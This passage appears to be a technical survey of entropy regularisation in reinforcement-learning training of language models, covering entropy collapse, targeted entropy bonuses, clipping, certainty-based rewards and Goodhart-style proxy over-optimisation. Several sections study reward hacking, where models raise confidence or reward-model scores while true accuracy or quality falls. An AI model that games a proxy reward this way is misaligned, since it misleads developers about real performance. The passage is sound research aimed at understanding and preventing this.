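Cui and colleagues trained 11 open models from four families with three algorithms, using neither a KL penalty nor any entropy control. Entropy fell towards zero while scores on validation problems rose. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, the models lost 73 per cent of their entropy and made 76 per cent of their eventual gains. The researchers summarised the runs with the formula

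R = d − c exp(H),

where R is the validation score and c and d are fitted constants. When entropy runs out, exp(H) equals 1 and the score stops at d − c. The two percentages are about what the formula predicts. For a model that starts at 0.37 nats, losing 73 per cent of the entropy brings 76 per cent of the available gain.

In their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that the gains come solely from the drop in entropy. The fit alone cannot support such a strong claim, because entropy and accuracy both change steadily during training, and two such quantities will fit a smooth curve whether or not one causes the other. In experiments described below, rewarding low entropy directly pushes entropy almost to zero while accuracy falls.

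Comparisons between methods are also evidence against using entropy as a measure of progress. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of managing entropy in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, but the models still solved 61 and 71 per cent, respectively, of the problems in MATH500, a standard test. The best 7B score with any method was 77.2 per cent. The methods' ranking by accuracy did not follow their ranking by entropy.

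Entropy collapse in such runs is a side effect of optimising the reward, since the objective contains no entropy term to over-optimise. Some loss of entropy is expected, because a model that has found the right method should be more certain. Collapse is harmful when the model becomes certain too early. If all the answers in a GRPO group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Hu and colleagues also cite evidence that collapse hurts performance on questions unlike those in the training data.

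### A collapse and an explosion in one project

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a project that trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. In the first run, which had no entropy control, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The answers in each group became similar, so their rewards stopped differing and learning stalled, although the run didn't crash. Entropy fell much faster in a separate coding project, where a 14-billion-parameter model was rewarded only for passing the tests. It dropped from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, and the model's outputs shrank to around four tokens.

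Verma then started new runs of the search agent with a constant entropy bonus on every token. With a large coefficient, entropy exploded and the model wrote incoherent text. With a smaller one, accuracy peaked temporarily and entropy exploded more slowly. Verma concludes that no constant coefficient can work, because the downward pressure on entropy changes during training while the bonus stays fixed. That explanation is plausible, but two failed settings are not enough to rule out all other constant coefficients.

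*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports that entropy collapsed under plain GRPO but exploded when an entropy term was added to the objective, which made the policy unstable. The explosion is over-optimisation of the entropy term, because entropy keeps rising while the model gets worse at its task.

### Why a uniform bonus can go wrong

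The size of the vocabulary sets how much entropy there is to gain. A model with 150,000 tokens has a maximum entropy of log 150,000, or 11.9 nats, at each position. Over an answer of 4,000 tokens with α = 0.001, the largest possible bonus is

0.001 × 4,000 × 11.9 ≈ 48,

while a correct answer earns a reward of 1. A model that starts at 0.37 nats per token already collects about 1.5. It could gain another 46 by choosing every token at random, and would lose at most 1 by doing so. If the algorithm counted entropy as part of the reward, pure noise would be the best policy.

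With an entropy cost, the comparison is less direct, because each update weighs only the entropy at the current position against the expected task reward. The danger then comes from the number of useless tokens. *TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a uniform bonus moves a little probability to each of more than 100,000 tokens that make no sense in context, and that these amounts add up. One wrong token can spoil the rest of a chain of reasoning, whereas an agent can often recover from a random move in an Atari game with about ten actions.

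If each step has a probability ε of producing a token that ruins the chain, a chain of T tokens contains no such token with probability (1 − ε)^T. At ε = 0.1 per cent, 97 per cent of 32-token chains are free of such tokens, compared with 60 per cent of 512-token chains and about 2 per cent of 4,000-token chains.

An entropy bonus shifts more probability to bad tokens when the model has less reward to lose by choosing them. Suppose, as an extreme case, that one token is right and 150,000 others ruin the answer. Let q be the chance of eventual success after the right token. The one-step formula for the best entropy-regularised policy gives odds of ruin of 150,000 × exp(−q/α). Keeping these odds below one in a thousand requires q to be at least 18.8 times α, which is 1.9 per cent at α = 0.001 and 19 per cent at α = 0.01. A bonus that would destroy a model that usually fails can therefore be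 tolerable for one that usually succeeds. The damage also compounds, because every ruined answer lowers q and leaves less reward to counter the bonus. Real algorithms rescale advantages and learn from noisy samples, so these thresholds are only a rough guide.

### The TRE experiments

Huang and colleagues tested the argument using PPO without a KL penalty on two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. One task was MATH, a set of competition problems, with up to 8,192 tokens per answer. Another was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target, with up to 512 tokens per answer. Each task had 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems, and the researchers sampled eight answers to each test problem.

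The first experiments varied the length limit on the smaller model. With limits of 512 tokens for MATH and 32 for Countdown, coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 improved accuracy. At 4,096 tokens and above, every coefficient tested lowered accuracy on MATH. On Countdown, α = 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points at 32 tokens. At 512 tokens it lowered accuracy by 64.1 points, from plain PPO's 64.12 per cent to almost zero. Before training, the model solved 2.5 per cent of Countdown problems, which is just above the rough threshold for α = 0.001 and far below the one for α = 0.01.

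Their alternative, trust region entropy (TRE), adds entropy only among tokens that are already likely under the model. One version uses the two most likely tokens. The other, TRE-P, uses the smallest set of tokens that together hold 99 per cent of the probability. TRE rescales the probabilities within the set to sum to one and computes their entropy. It then multiplies this by log 150,000 divided by the logarithm of the set's size, so that the largest possible bonus stays the same whatever the set's size. If the set contains a single token, the bonus is zero.

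The table gives the percentage of sampled answers that were correct, with α = 0.001 for both entropy bonuses.

| Method | MATH, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B | MATH, 7B | Countdown, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no bonus | 57.04 | 64.12 | 73.52 | 72.38 |
| Uniform entropy bonus | 56.64 | 63.20 | 73.66 | 72.60 |
| KL-Cov | 58.23 | 66.50 | 73.79 | 73.40 |
| TRE-P | 58.28 | 66.96 | 74.27 | 75.30 |

At α = 0.001 the uniform bonus did almost nothing. Its effects are all smaller than one point in either direction, and the table has a single figure for each setting, so they could be noise, whereas the collapse at α = 0.01 is far too large for that. The calculation that gives 48 describes what the objective permits, and training at α = 0.001 came nowhere near it.

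TRE's gains on Countdown are more convincing than those on MATH, and they support the idea that the harm from an entropy bonus comes from unlikely tokens. With a set of two tokens, the scaling factor is about 17, so TRE encourages entropy between the leading candidates much more strongly than the uniform bonus does, and accuracy still improves. Widening TRE-P's set from 99 to 99.9 per cent of the probability lowered the smaller model's Countdown score from 66.96 to 65.7 per cent. The small losses from a mild uniform bonus, if they are real, therefore look like a side effect of spreading probability over a large vocabulary. The collapse at α = 0.01 combines this side effect with over-optimisation of the entropy term.

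TRE's lead over KL-Cov is harder to interpret because the comparison may not show KL-Cov at its best. Huang and colleagues applied the KL-Cov penalty to the top 20 per cent of tokens, whereas *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) applied it to the top 0.02 per cent.

A reward model scored the answers on a third task, general instruction following. TRE-P raised the smaller model's average score from 3.24 to 3.88, close to the top of the reward model's range of −3.5 to 4.0. Huang and colleagues treated the score as the true objective and left reward hacking out of their study. The increase shows better optimisation of the proxy, but the answers may or may not have improved.

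### Adding entropy only where a choice matters

TRE restricts the entropy bonus to certain tokens at each position. Position-aware entropy calibration (*PAEC*; Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also restricts it to certain positions, because much of a long answer is formatting and connecting words.

PAEC gives each position a score with two parts. The first is the entropy among the plausible tokens, divided by its maximum. The second is a coefficient times 2π₂/(π₁ + π₂), where π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities of the two most probable tokens, so this part is largest when the two are tied. A smooth threshold turns the scores into weights, and the algorithm computes a weighted average entropy in which uncertain positions count most. It treats the weights as constants when calculating the gradient, so the policy cannot increase the bonus by changing the weights.

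The objective contains a small bonus for this average and a penalty if it falls too low. PAEC records the average during the first updates as a baseline. If the average later drops below a set fraction of that baseline, the penalty grows with the square of the shortfall; otherwise it is zero. The bonus still applies above this floor, so PAEC limits the incentive to add entropy without removing it.

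In tests of PAEC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained for 720 updates and evaluated on five sets of mathematics problems. With a majority vote over several answers to each problem, PAEC averaged 41.6 per cent, compared with 35.5 for GRPO and 38.7 for a method that adapts the entropy coefficient. PAEC scored 38.8 without the penalty and 38.3 without the position weights. Its lead over the adaptive method was much smaller for single answers, at 32.7 per cent against 32.4.

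Three of the five test sets come from AIME, an American competition, and have 30 problems each. Solving one more AIME problem raises the five-set average by 0.67 points, so about four problems could account for PAEC's lead over the adaptive method, though its lead over plain GRPO is more robust.

### Changing the clipping instead

PPO and GRPO also limit how much one update can change a token's probability. They divide the new probability by the old one and stop rewarding changes that move this ratio outside a range, usually 0.8 to 1.2. The upper limit mainly restricts rare tokens. A successful token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before the limit applies, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1.

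DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, raises only the upper clipping limit, a change called Clip-Higher. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* gives the range as 0.8 to 1.28. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested the two limits separately on mathematics problems. Removing the upper limit raised entropy, and removing the lower one reduced it. The paper concludes that suitable limits can prevent collapse without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty.

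In Verma's search project, Clip-Higher only delayed the collapse. In a run that added Clip-Cov, with the entropy coefficient set to zero, entropy oscillated and then drifted down from about 0.73 to 0.64. The effect on accuracy is much less certain. The best checkpoint scored 66.7 per cent on about 36 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, but two later evaluations on 500 questions gave 55.6 and 44.0 per cent.

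Clip-Cov can also fail badly. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, it had the best average of all the methods at 3B, but its 7B run fell from 60.8 per cent on MATH500 at step 3,600 to 0.2 per cent at step 4,000 and never recovered. Answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2 to 1.0 per cent. Once nearly every answer failed, most updates contained no differences in reward and no tokens for Clip-Cov to act on. Over-optimisation of an entropy term cannot explain this collapse, because Clip-Cov adds no entropy bonus.

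### Whether strong systems need an entropy bonus

Some successful systems use an entropy bonus and others do not. Skywork Open Reasoner 1 was trained with an entropy bonus that had an adaptive coefficient, as Yang and colleagues note in *PAEC*. DAPO has no entropy bonus and relies on Clip-Higher. According to Verma, DAPO's developers reported that it outperformed DeepSeek's earlier R1-Zero system on AIME with half the training steps.

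Some runs need neither remedy. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming problems using plain GRPO, with no KL penalty. Its entropy was still 0.92 after 100 steps, while the entropy of models trained on other rewards fell from about 1.05 to between 0.10 and 0.21. This does not contradict the collapses that others found in longer training, because the model had learned from 800,000 reasoning examples before reinforcement learning and 100 steps is a short run.

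The disagreement therefore stems partly from differences in the starting model, answer length, clipping limits and training duration, all of which affect whether entropy falls too far. The case against using a fixed, uniform entropy bonus on long answers is fairly strong, since the bonus helps little at small coefficients and can do serious harm at larger ones. The evidence does not favour any one replacement. At 7B, *Not All Entropy Is Equal* found KL-Cov best on the average of five tests and DAPO best on MATH500 under greedy decoding.

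### When low entropy is the reward

Other work reverses the sign of the entropy term and rewards the model for being certain. If a model tends to be more confident when it is right, its confidence can serve as a proxy reward, so no one has to supply correct answers or write tests.

Jin and colleagues compared four such rewards on 6,753 programming problems. Token entropy is the negative of the average entropy per token. Trajectory entropy is the average log-probability of the tokens that the model actually wrote. Probability disparity is the average difference in probability between the two most likely tokens. Self-certainty is the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to the policy's distribution, so rewarding it pushes the policy away from uniform, the opposite of an entropy bonus.

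All four certainty rewards gave respectable results early on. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the token-entropy reward reached 16.6 per cent accuracy at step 30, while GRPO with real tests as its reward was at 15.4 per cent at step 100. By step 100, answers under the certainty rewards had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, compared with about 5,300 under GRPO. Words associated with reasoning became much rarer, and repetition increased. With self-certainty as the reward, accuracy fell to 9.3 per cent by step 200.

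Some runs in the paper's ablations failed in the opposite direction, with answers that grew to fill the 8,192-token limit while their entropy approached zero. The reward averages over tokens, so both a short, confident answer and a long, predictable repetition can score well.

This is a clear case of over-optimising an entropy term, because confidence kept rising while accuracy fell. Training also made confidence a worse proxy for correctness. Jin and colleagues found that self-certainty training raised the model's confidence in both correct and incorrect programs, so the confidence scores of the two groups overlapped more than they did after GRPO.

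A weak KL penalty slowed the decline but did not prevent it. The table shows accuracy on LiveCodeBench for the 1.5B model, with the penalty coefficient β set to 0 or 0.005.

| Reward | Peak, β = 0 | Final, β = 0 | Peak, β = 0.005 | Final, β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.2% | 9.3% | 15.0% | 13.0% |
| Token entropy | 16.6% | 13.9% | 16.0% | 12.7% |
| Trajectory entropy | 15.1% | 13.9% | 15.3% | 14.2% |
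| Probability disparity | 15.0% | 13.3% | 15.9% | 14.1% |

The penalty's apparent benefit for self-certainty is partly due to timing, since the result with the penalty is from step 80 and the result without it is from step 200. For token entropy, training with the penalty still collapsed, but into short answers instead of very long ones, and accuracy was slightly lower. At 7B, the penalty again slowed the loss of entropy but did not improve final accuracy much.

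A simplified calculation shows why a small penalty cannot stop the collapse. Suppose the reward is the log-probability of the whole answer under the current policy. Its average is −H, and the objective becomes

E[log π] − β D(π ‖ π_ref) = −(1 − β) H + β E[log π_ref].

For any β below 1, both terms are largest when the policy always gives the single answer with the highest probability under the reference policy. The penalty influences which answer that is, but the optimal policy is still deterministic. The threshold of 1 does not apply to Jin and colleagues' experiments, because they average the reward over tokens and rescale it within each group. The rescaling also makes even tiny differences in confidence produce full-sized updates, so the pressure does not fade as the answers become more alike.

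The early gains may have little to do with rewarding confidence specifically. In another set of runs by Jin and colleagues, with a limit of 16,384 tokens during training, a random reward gave 15.2 per cent on LiveCodeBench, compared with 14.5 for the best certainty reward and 18.5 for GRPO. Starting with certainty training did not help GRPO either. Switching to GRPO after 50 steps of self-certainty gave 15.1 per cent, about the same as using GRPO from the beginning, and switching after 105 steps gave 12.0.

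According to Jin and colleagues, earlier researchers obtained good results on mathematics by rewarding models for low entropy or for agreement among their own answers. Later analyses found reward hacking, reduced exploration and collapse when confidence no longer matched correctness. When the majority answer is wrong, rewarding agreement reinforces it.

Qwen3-4B was an exception to this pattern in Jin and colleagues' experiments. With self-certainty as the reward, it reached 41.5 per cent on LiveCodeBench, compared with 34.6 per cent with GRPO, and stayed ahead until training ended at step 105. The researchers suggest that a sufficiently capable model can benefit from certainty rewards without severe collapse. Size alone cannot explain this, because the 7B model, which was older and specialised for code, did worse with all four certainty rewards than with GRPO.

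## What entropy regularisation does when the reward is wrong

In most of the control and mathematics experiments so far, the reward was close to what the designers wanted, and the problems came from too much or too little entropy. When the reward itself is wrong, entropy may have another benefit, because a policy that spreads its choices over several promising actions depends less on the reward being accurate for any one of them. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) formalised this intuition as a theorem in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* and suggested that the result might be useful for learned or misspecified rewards.

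### Entropy as a worst case over rewards

Take a one-step problem with a finite number of actions. Let r be the training reward, and let r′ be another reward that might be the true one. The theorem concerns every r′ that satisfies

Σ exp( (r(a) − r′(a))/α ) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over the actions. For any policy π, the lowest expected value of r′ over this set is exactly E[r] + αH(π), the maximum-entropy objective. The policy that maximises this objective therefore also has the best worst case over the set.

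To prove this, let d(a) = r(a) − r′(a), the amount by which the training reward overstates the value of action a. Let S be the sum in the condition and let q(a) = exp(d(a)/α)/S. The numbers q(a) are positive and add up to one, so they form a probability distribution. Taking logarithms and averaging over the policy's actions gives

E[d] = α E[log q] + α log S.

The condition makes log S zero or negative. The average of log q is at most the average of log π, because the gap between them is a KL divergence, and the average of log π is −H(π). So E[d] is at most −αH(π), and

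E[r′] = E[r] − E[d] ≥ E[r] + αH(π).

The two sides are equal when r′(a) = r(a) − α log π(a), which is the worst reward in the set for that policy.

For tasks with many steps, Eysenbach and Levine limit the average of log S over the states the policy visits. The altered reward can then differ greatly from the original in some states if it differs less in others. Their main theorem sets the limit to an unspecified positive constant, but exact equality needs a limit of zero, which they use in an appendix.

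### Which errors the theorem covers

Eysenbach and Levine illustrate the set with two actions that have training rewards of 2 and 1. At α = 1 the best policy takes the first action 73 per cent of the time, and its objective is worth 2.31. The condition becomes

exp(2 − r′₁) + exp(1 − r′₂) ≤ 1.

Both terms are positive, so neither can exceed 1, which means that r′₁ is at least 2 and r′₂ at least 1. Every reward in the set is higher than the training reward for both actions, and the worst gives 2.31 for either action. With a finite number of actions, no reward in the set is smaller than the original, although Eysenbach and Levine describe the set as rewards that are not much smaller. Even the training reward is outside the set, and they acknowledge that maximum-entropy learning is not robust with respect to the reward it is trained on.

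This is a serious limitation, because over-optimisation usually comes from actions that the proxy reward overrates. If the first action's true reward is −2 instead of 2, the theorem gives no guarantee, and the policy earns −1.19 on average. With continuous actions, the set also includes rewards r′ that are lower than r where the policy is concentrated, because a probability density can exceed 1. But the guarantee then depends on the units used to measure the action, as the entropy does.

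Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, avoid the problem by analysing the entropy bonus as a KL penalty towards a uniform policy. The proof works in the same way for any reference policy and gives the condition

Σ π_ref(a) exp( (r(a) − r′(a))/β ) ≤ 1.

The training reward now satisfies the condition exactly. The worst reward in the set is r(a) − β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)), which is lower than r for actions the policy takes more often than the reference policy does, and higher for the others. The table applies both conditions to the two-action example, with coefficients of 1 and a uniform reference policy.

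| True rewards of the two actions | In the entropy set? | In the KL set? | Expected true reward of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1.15 | Yes | Yes | 3.23 |
| 2 and 1 (the training reward) | No | Yes | 1.73 |
| 1.5 and 3 | No | Yes | 1.90 |
| 1.62 and 1.62 (worst in the KL set) | No | Yes | 1.62 |
| 1 and 1 | No | No | 1.00 |
| −2 and 1 | No | No | −1.19 |

The trained policy is the same under both analyses because the two objectives differ only by the constant α log n. However, the guaranteed minimum is 2.31 over the entropy set and 1.62 over the KL set.

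The same constant explains an apparent contradiction about regularisation strength. Eysenbach and Levine were surprised to find that a larger α makes the entropy set smaller, whereas Brekelmans and colleagues found that a stronger penalty makes the KL set larger. Both results are correct, but the larger set comes with a weaker guarantee. In the two-action example, as the coefficient rises from 0.1 to 1 to 10, the guaranteed minimum falls from 1.93 to 1.62 to 1.51, close to the 1.5 that a uniformly random policy earns under the training reward.

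### Overrated actions remain a problem

The KL set includes some overestimates, but only within narrow limits. Each term in the condition must be below 1 if the others are positive, so r can overstate the value of an action by less than β log(1/π_ref(a)). For the two actions above, this limit is 0.69 at β = 1. Any overestimate must also be accompanied by underestimates elsewhere, because the exponential function is convex and the condition therefore requires the average error under the reference policy to be zero or negative. A reward that overstates the value of one action and is correct for all the others, like the reward model in the three-answer example, is outside the set for every β.

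One can bring such an error into the set by adding the same constant c to every true reward, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The guarantee then falls by the same amount. The smallest constant that works is

c = β log Σ π_ref(a) exp( (r(a) − r′(a))/β ).

For true rewards of −2 and 1, c is about 3.3, and the guarantee falls from 1.62 to about −1.7. The trained policy earns −1.19, which is better than the guarantee but worse than the −0.5 a uniformly random policy would earn. Because of the exponential, a few large errors can also dominate c, even if the reference policy rarely takes the actions where they occur.

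In longer tasks, the KL condition applies to each state separately. If the proxy overrates every action in a state by the same amount, that error is also outside the set, and the policy may seek out the overrated state. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the worst-case reward under policy entropy depends only on the action probabilities in each state. It therefore does not depend on how often the policy visits the state, which matters when an agent keeps circling in one part of a game to collect reward.

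Real proxies also tend to make related errors in many states at once. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that robustness and regularisation are equivalent when errors in different states are independent, but not when a constraint links them. Protecting against linked errors requires solving the worst-case problem directly. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the equivalence to another class of reward errors and uses it to avoid searching for the worst reward.

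### An imaginary opponent

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove a more general version. They treat regularised training as a game in which an imaginary opponent picks a new reward to minimise the agent's best achievable return, but incurs a penalty for departing from the original reward. Any concave objective over the occupancy measure corresponds to some such penalty. For SAC, the penalty grows exponentially wherever the new reward falls below the original.

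Husain and colleagues also prove that the regularised policy is optimal, in the ordinary sense, for the opponent's chosen reward. This is a weak guarantee for entropy and KL regularisation, because Brekelmans and colleagues show that the opponent's reward makes all actions in a state equally valuable, as in the example, where both actions had a reward of 1.62. Every policy is then optimal for that reward, including the worst policy for the original task.

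Brekelmans and colleagues also calculated the opponent's reward in a small grid world, where the agent gets 5 points for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. When the agent is next to the pill, the opponent lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving up or down towards the water. With strong regularisation, the agent hedges against large changes of this kind, so it sometimes steps the wrong way. This is useful if the water might be harmless and the pill worthless, but if the original reward was right, it only makes the agent step into the water more often.

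The experimental evidence for reward robustness is also weaker than it looks. Eysenbach and Levine trained SAC and algorithms without an entropy bonus on four simulated control tasks, then scored each policy with the altered reward r − log π. Only SAC did well, although a standard algorithm matched it on the ordinary reward. The average of r − log π is the average ordinary reward plus the policy's entropy, so the test scores policies on the kind of objective that SAC maximises. It does not show how SAC would do under a reward that a designer had specified wrongly.

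Their tests with altered environments are more informative, but they concern a different problem, because the goal stayed the same. When the researchers moved the hole in a peg-insertion task by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, in the direction worst for each policy, only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded. It had learned several routes to the hole, while the standard policy always used one.

### Entropy as a limit on optimisation pressure

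The theorems describe the worst case over a set of errors that may not include the real one. A more direct approach is to choose a true reward and a proxy, train on the proxy at different values of α, and measure the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* did this on problems small enough for value iteration, a standard planning method, to compute the regularised policies, so poor exploration and neural-network errors did not affect the results.

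The researchers used two kinds of regularised policy. The first is optimal for the maximum-entropy objective, which adds a reward for entropy. The second is a Boltzmann policy, which chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q*(s,a)/α), where Q*(s,a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s and then following the best unregularised policy. The Boltzmann policy is also random, but Q* doesn't include any reward for future entropy.

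*Optimisation pressure* is defined as λ = e^(−α), where α is the weight on the entropy term. The policy is uniformly random at λ = 0, where α is infinite, and maximises only the proxy at λ = 1, where α is zero. The tests covered 27 levels of λ between 0.01 and 0.99, which correspond to α from about 4.6 down to 0.01.

To measure how far the true reward falls, the researchers rescaled each reward so that the worst policy has a return of 0 and the best a return of 1. The *normalised drop height* is the highest true return at any pressure minus the true return at full pressure. A value of 0.1 means that optimising past the peak lowered the true return by a tenth of the range between the worst policy and the best.

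There were four types of problem:

- Gridworlds of up to 14 by 14 squares, where the agent can move in four directions or wait.
- Cliff problems on grids of up to 9 by 9, where each move beside the cliff carries a 50 per cent chance of falling off.
- Random problems with 2 to 512 states and random transitions between them.
- Trees up to nine levels deep, where half of the final nodes end the episode and the rest lead back to the start.

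For each problem, the researchers drew two random rewards, set between 10 and 90 per cent of the values to zero, and used one as the true reward. They blended the two in different proportions to create ten proxies, from close matches to poor ones. They also varied the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.99.

The true reward eventually fell in 19.3 per cent of the 30,400 data points. The two kinds of policy gave similar results, so the falls do not depend on the entropy reward. In the other 80.7 per cent, the true reward was at least as high at full pressure as at any lower pressure, and extra entropy could not increase it.

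The 19.3 per cent figure depends on how the researchers generated the rewards, so it does not estimate how often real training goes wrong. Random errors are spread over the whole problem, whereas a reward model's errors may be concentrated on unusual outputs. The experiments still show that over-optimisation can occur without a neural network or a game that has a clever exploit.

In a follow-up on random problems, falls were larger when the proxy was less similar to the true reward, and slightly larger when the agent gave more weight to the distant future. The number of states made no detectable difference. The researchers call the effect of the number of actions surprisingly significant, but the correlation was only −0.06. Even for a proxy unrelated to the true reward, the average fall on their fitted line was only about 3 per cent of the range. This average includes the many cases without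 any fall.

### Why the true reward turns down

The explanation uses the occupancy measure, η. A policy's expected return is

J = Σ η(s,a) R(s,a).

The return is linear in the occupancy measure η, so each reward defines a direction in the space of occupancy measures. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. Maximising a reward means going as far as possible in its direction within the polytope, which leads to a corner.

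The angle between two rewards measures how much they disagree. It is calculated after removing any part of each reward that does not affect the ranking of policies. At an angle of zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically, and at 180 degrees they rank them in opposite orders.

A small example shows how the true return can fall. An agent meets two situations in turn and has two actions in each. Let p and q be its probabilities of taking the first action in the two situations. The proxy return is 3p + q and the true return is 3p − q, so the proxy favours the better action in the first situation and the worse one in the second. The policies form a square with the four deterministic policies at its corners, and the angle between the rewards is about 37 degrees.

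The uniform policy is in the middle of the square, at p = q = 0.5, and has a true return of 1. The steepest route up the proxy increases p three times as fast as q. It reaches the edge of the square at p = 1 and q = 0.67, where the true return is 2.33. Since p can't rise any further, the route then follows the edge, gaining proxy reward only by raising q, and ends at the corner p = q = 1, where the true return is only 2. The corner with the highest true return, 3, is at the other end of that edge.

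Entropy-regularised policies follow a smoother version of this route because they give every action a non-zero probability. In the example, the true return peaks at about 2.15 when α is 0.76, then declines towards 2.

In larger problems, the route can reach many faces of the polytope and turn at each one. The first stretch, which starts inside the polytope, increases both rewards as long as the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. Each later turn takes the route further from the proxy's direction, so the next stretch is more likely to reduce the true reward. A small angle between the rewards makes this less likely, which fits the experimental results.

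### A stopping rule and its price

This geometry leads to a rule for stopping before the true reward can fall. Suppose one knows that the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy. After each step of training, divide the gain in proxy return by the distance that the occupancy measure has moved. Training should stop at the last policy before this ratio falls below

sin(θ) × the length of the proxy reward,

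where the length is that of the reward vector after the removal of the parts that do not affect the ranking.

In the proof, if a training step makes an angle φ with the proxy reward, some true reward within θ of the proxy makes an angle of φ + θ with the step. The step lowers that true reward if φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently if cos φ < sin θ. The gain in proxy reward per unit of distance, divided by the length of the proxy reward, equals cos φ.

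In the square, the proxy rises by 3.16 per unit of distance before the turn and by 1 after it. The threshold is 0.6 × 3.16, or 1.90. The rule therefore stops training at the turn, where the true return on this route is highest. But it would also stop there if the proxy were perfectly accurate, and the agent would then earn 3.67 instead of 4.

The stopping rule prevented a fall in true reward in every experiment, but it often stopped training too soon. The table shows the percentage of true reward lost as a result for policies trained with the entropy reward. The figures for Boltzmann policies differ from these by at most about two percentage points.

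| Problem | Mean loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random problems | 10.4 | 0.1 |
| Trees | 20.1 | 9.6 |
| Gridworlds, random rewards | 28.8 | 21.1 |
| Gridworlds, rewarded path | 41.2 | 36.1 |
| Cliffs | 44.5 | 44.4 |

Within each type of problem, the results ranged from a gain to the loss of nearly all the reward. Where the true reward would have fallen, the average loss from stopping, according to the fitted trend, is about 39 per cent for very small falls and zero once the fall reaches about a fifth of the range. The trend explains only 23 per cent of the variation, but it suggests that the stopping rule is worth using only against large falls. The researchers recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

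The rule also depends on θ, which engineers rarely know. If the assumed θ is too small, the true reward may fall as far as it would without the rule, and if the assumed θ is too large, training stops earlier than necessary. Engineers can estimate θ by evaluating some policies with an expensive but trustworthy measure, such as expert judgement. Occupancy measures are also hard to calculate in large problems, and estimates from sampled behaviour can be noisy.

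*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* describes two possible improvements to early stopping. One is to collect more information about the true reward when training reaches the threshold, then continue with a better proxy and a smaller θ. The other is to replace early stopping with a regulariser that penalises the part of the occupancy measure orthogonal to the proxy. Maximising the regularised objective gives the best worst case over all policies, not just those on one training path. Unlike an entropy bonus, the penalty depends on the assumed size of the error in the reward.

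### Limiting pressure by acting at random

The experiments support the idea that more entropy can limit exploitation of a bad proxy, but in about four cases out of five the true reward did not fall late in training. Someone who sees only the proxy reward cannot tell whether such a fall will happen. Using a high α therefore means giving up a lot of performance to guard against a fall that may not come, and the theorems of Eysenbach and Levine and of Brekelmans and colleagues do not show that it protects against the most worrying errors.

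*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a related conclusion in a more abstract setting. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent does worse by maximising a proxy than by acting without any information about the true reward, unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of that information. Under certain conditions, however, even a little information can improve on current performance if the agent's capabilities are restricted enough, which the paper calls Goldilocks' law. The result supports limiting optimisation in general, but entropy regularisation limits it specifically by making the agent act more randomly.

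Random behaviour can be dangerous even when the reward is correct. Suppose a robot's reward correctly puts a fatal move 5 points below the only safe alternative. At α = 1, the best entropy-regularised policy still makes the fatal move 0.7 per cent of the time, and over 100 such choices the chance of making it at least once is 49 per cent. The stopping rule may do badly in the cliff problems for a similar reason, since it leaves the agent with a more random policy where wrong moves do a lot of harm. The cliff problems also had different rewards from the others, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of randomness.

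A larger penalty for failure greatly reduces the danger. With a gap of 15 points instead of 5, the chance of a fatal move over 100 choices drops to about 0.003 per cent. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) finds that combining entropy regularisation with failure penalties can make an agent safer. Its policies avoided failure even with more action noise than in training. A likely reason is that few actions are safe near a cliff, so an agent rewarded for future entropy keeps its distance.

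Too much entropy can undo such benefits. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested ten PPO controllers at each of five entropy coefficients on two chaotic systems with noisy observations. More entropy made the controllers more robust up to an intermediate coefficient. Beyond that, robustness kept improving on one system but got worse on the other.

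Both papers study noise in tasks where the reward is correct. The protection in *Viability of Future Actions* also depends on the reward penalising the failure, so it does not cover harms the designers forgot to penalise.

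## How true quality changes as a reward model is optimised

The true reward of a model's answer is roughly how good people would judge it to be, so measuring it means paying people to read many answers. Researchers at OpenAI did this in 2020 for models that summarise Reddit posts. They trained several policies against one reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked people to compare the policies' summaries with reference summaries. A little optimisation produced summaries that people liked better. As the KL divergence from the starting policy grew further, people liked the summaries less, although the reward model predicted continued improvement. For the most heavily optimised policies, its predictions were negatively correlated with people's choices.

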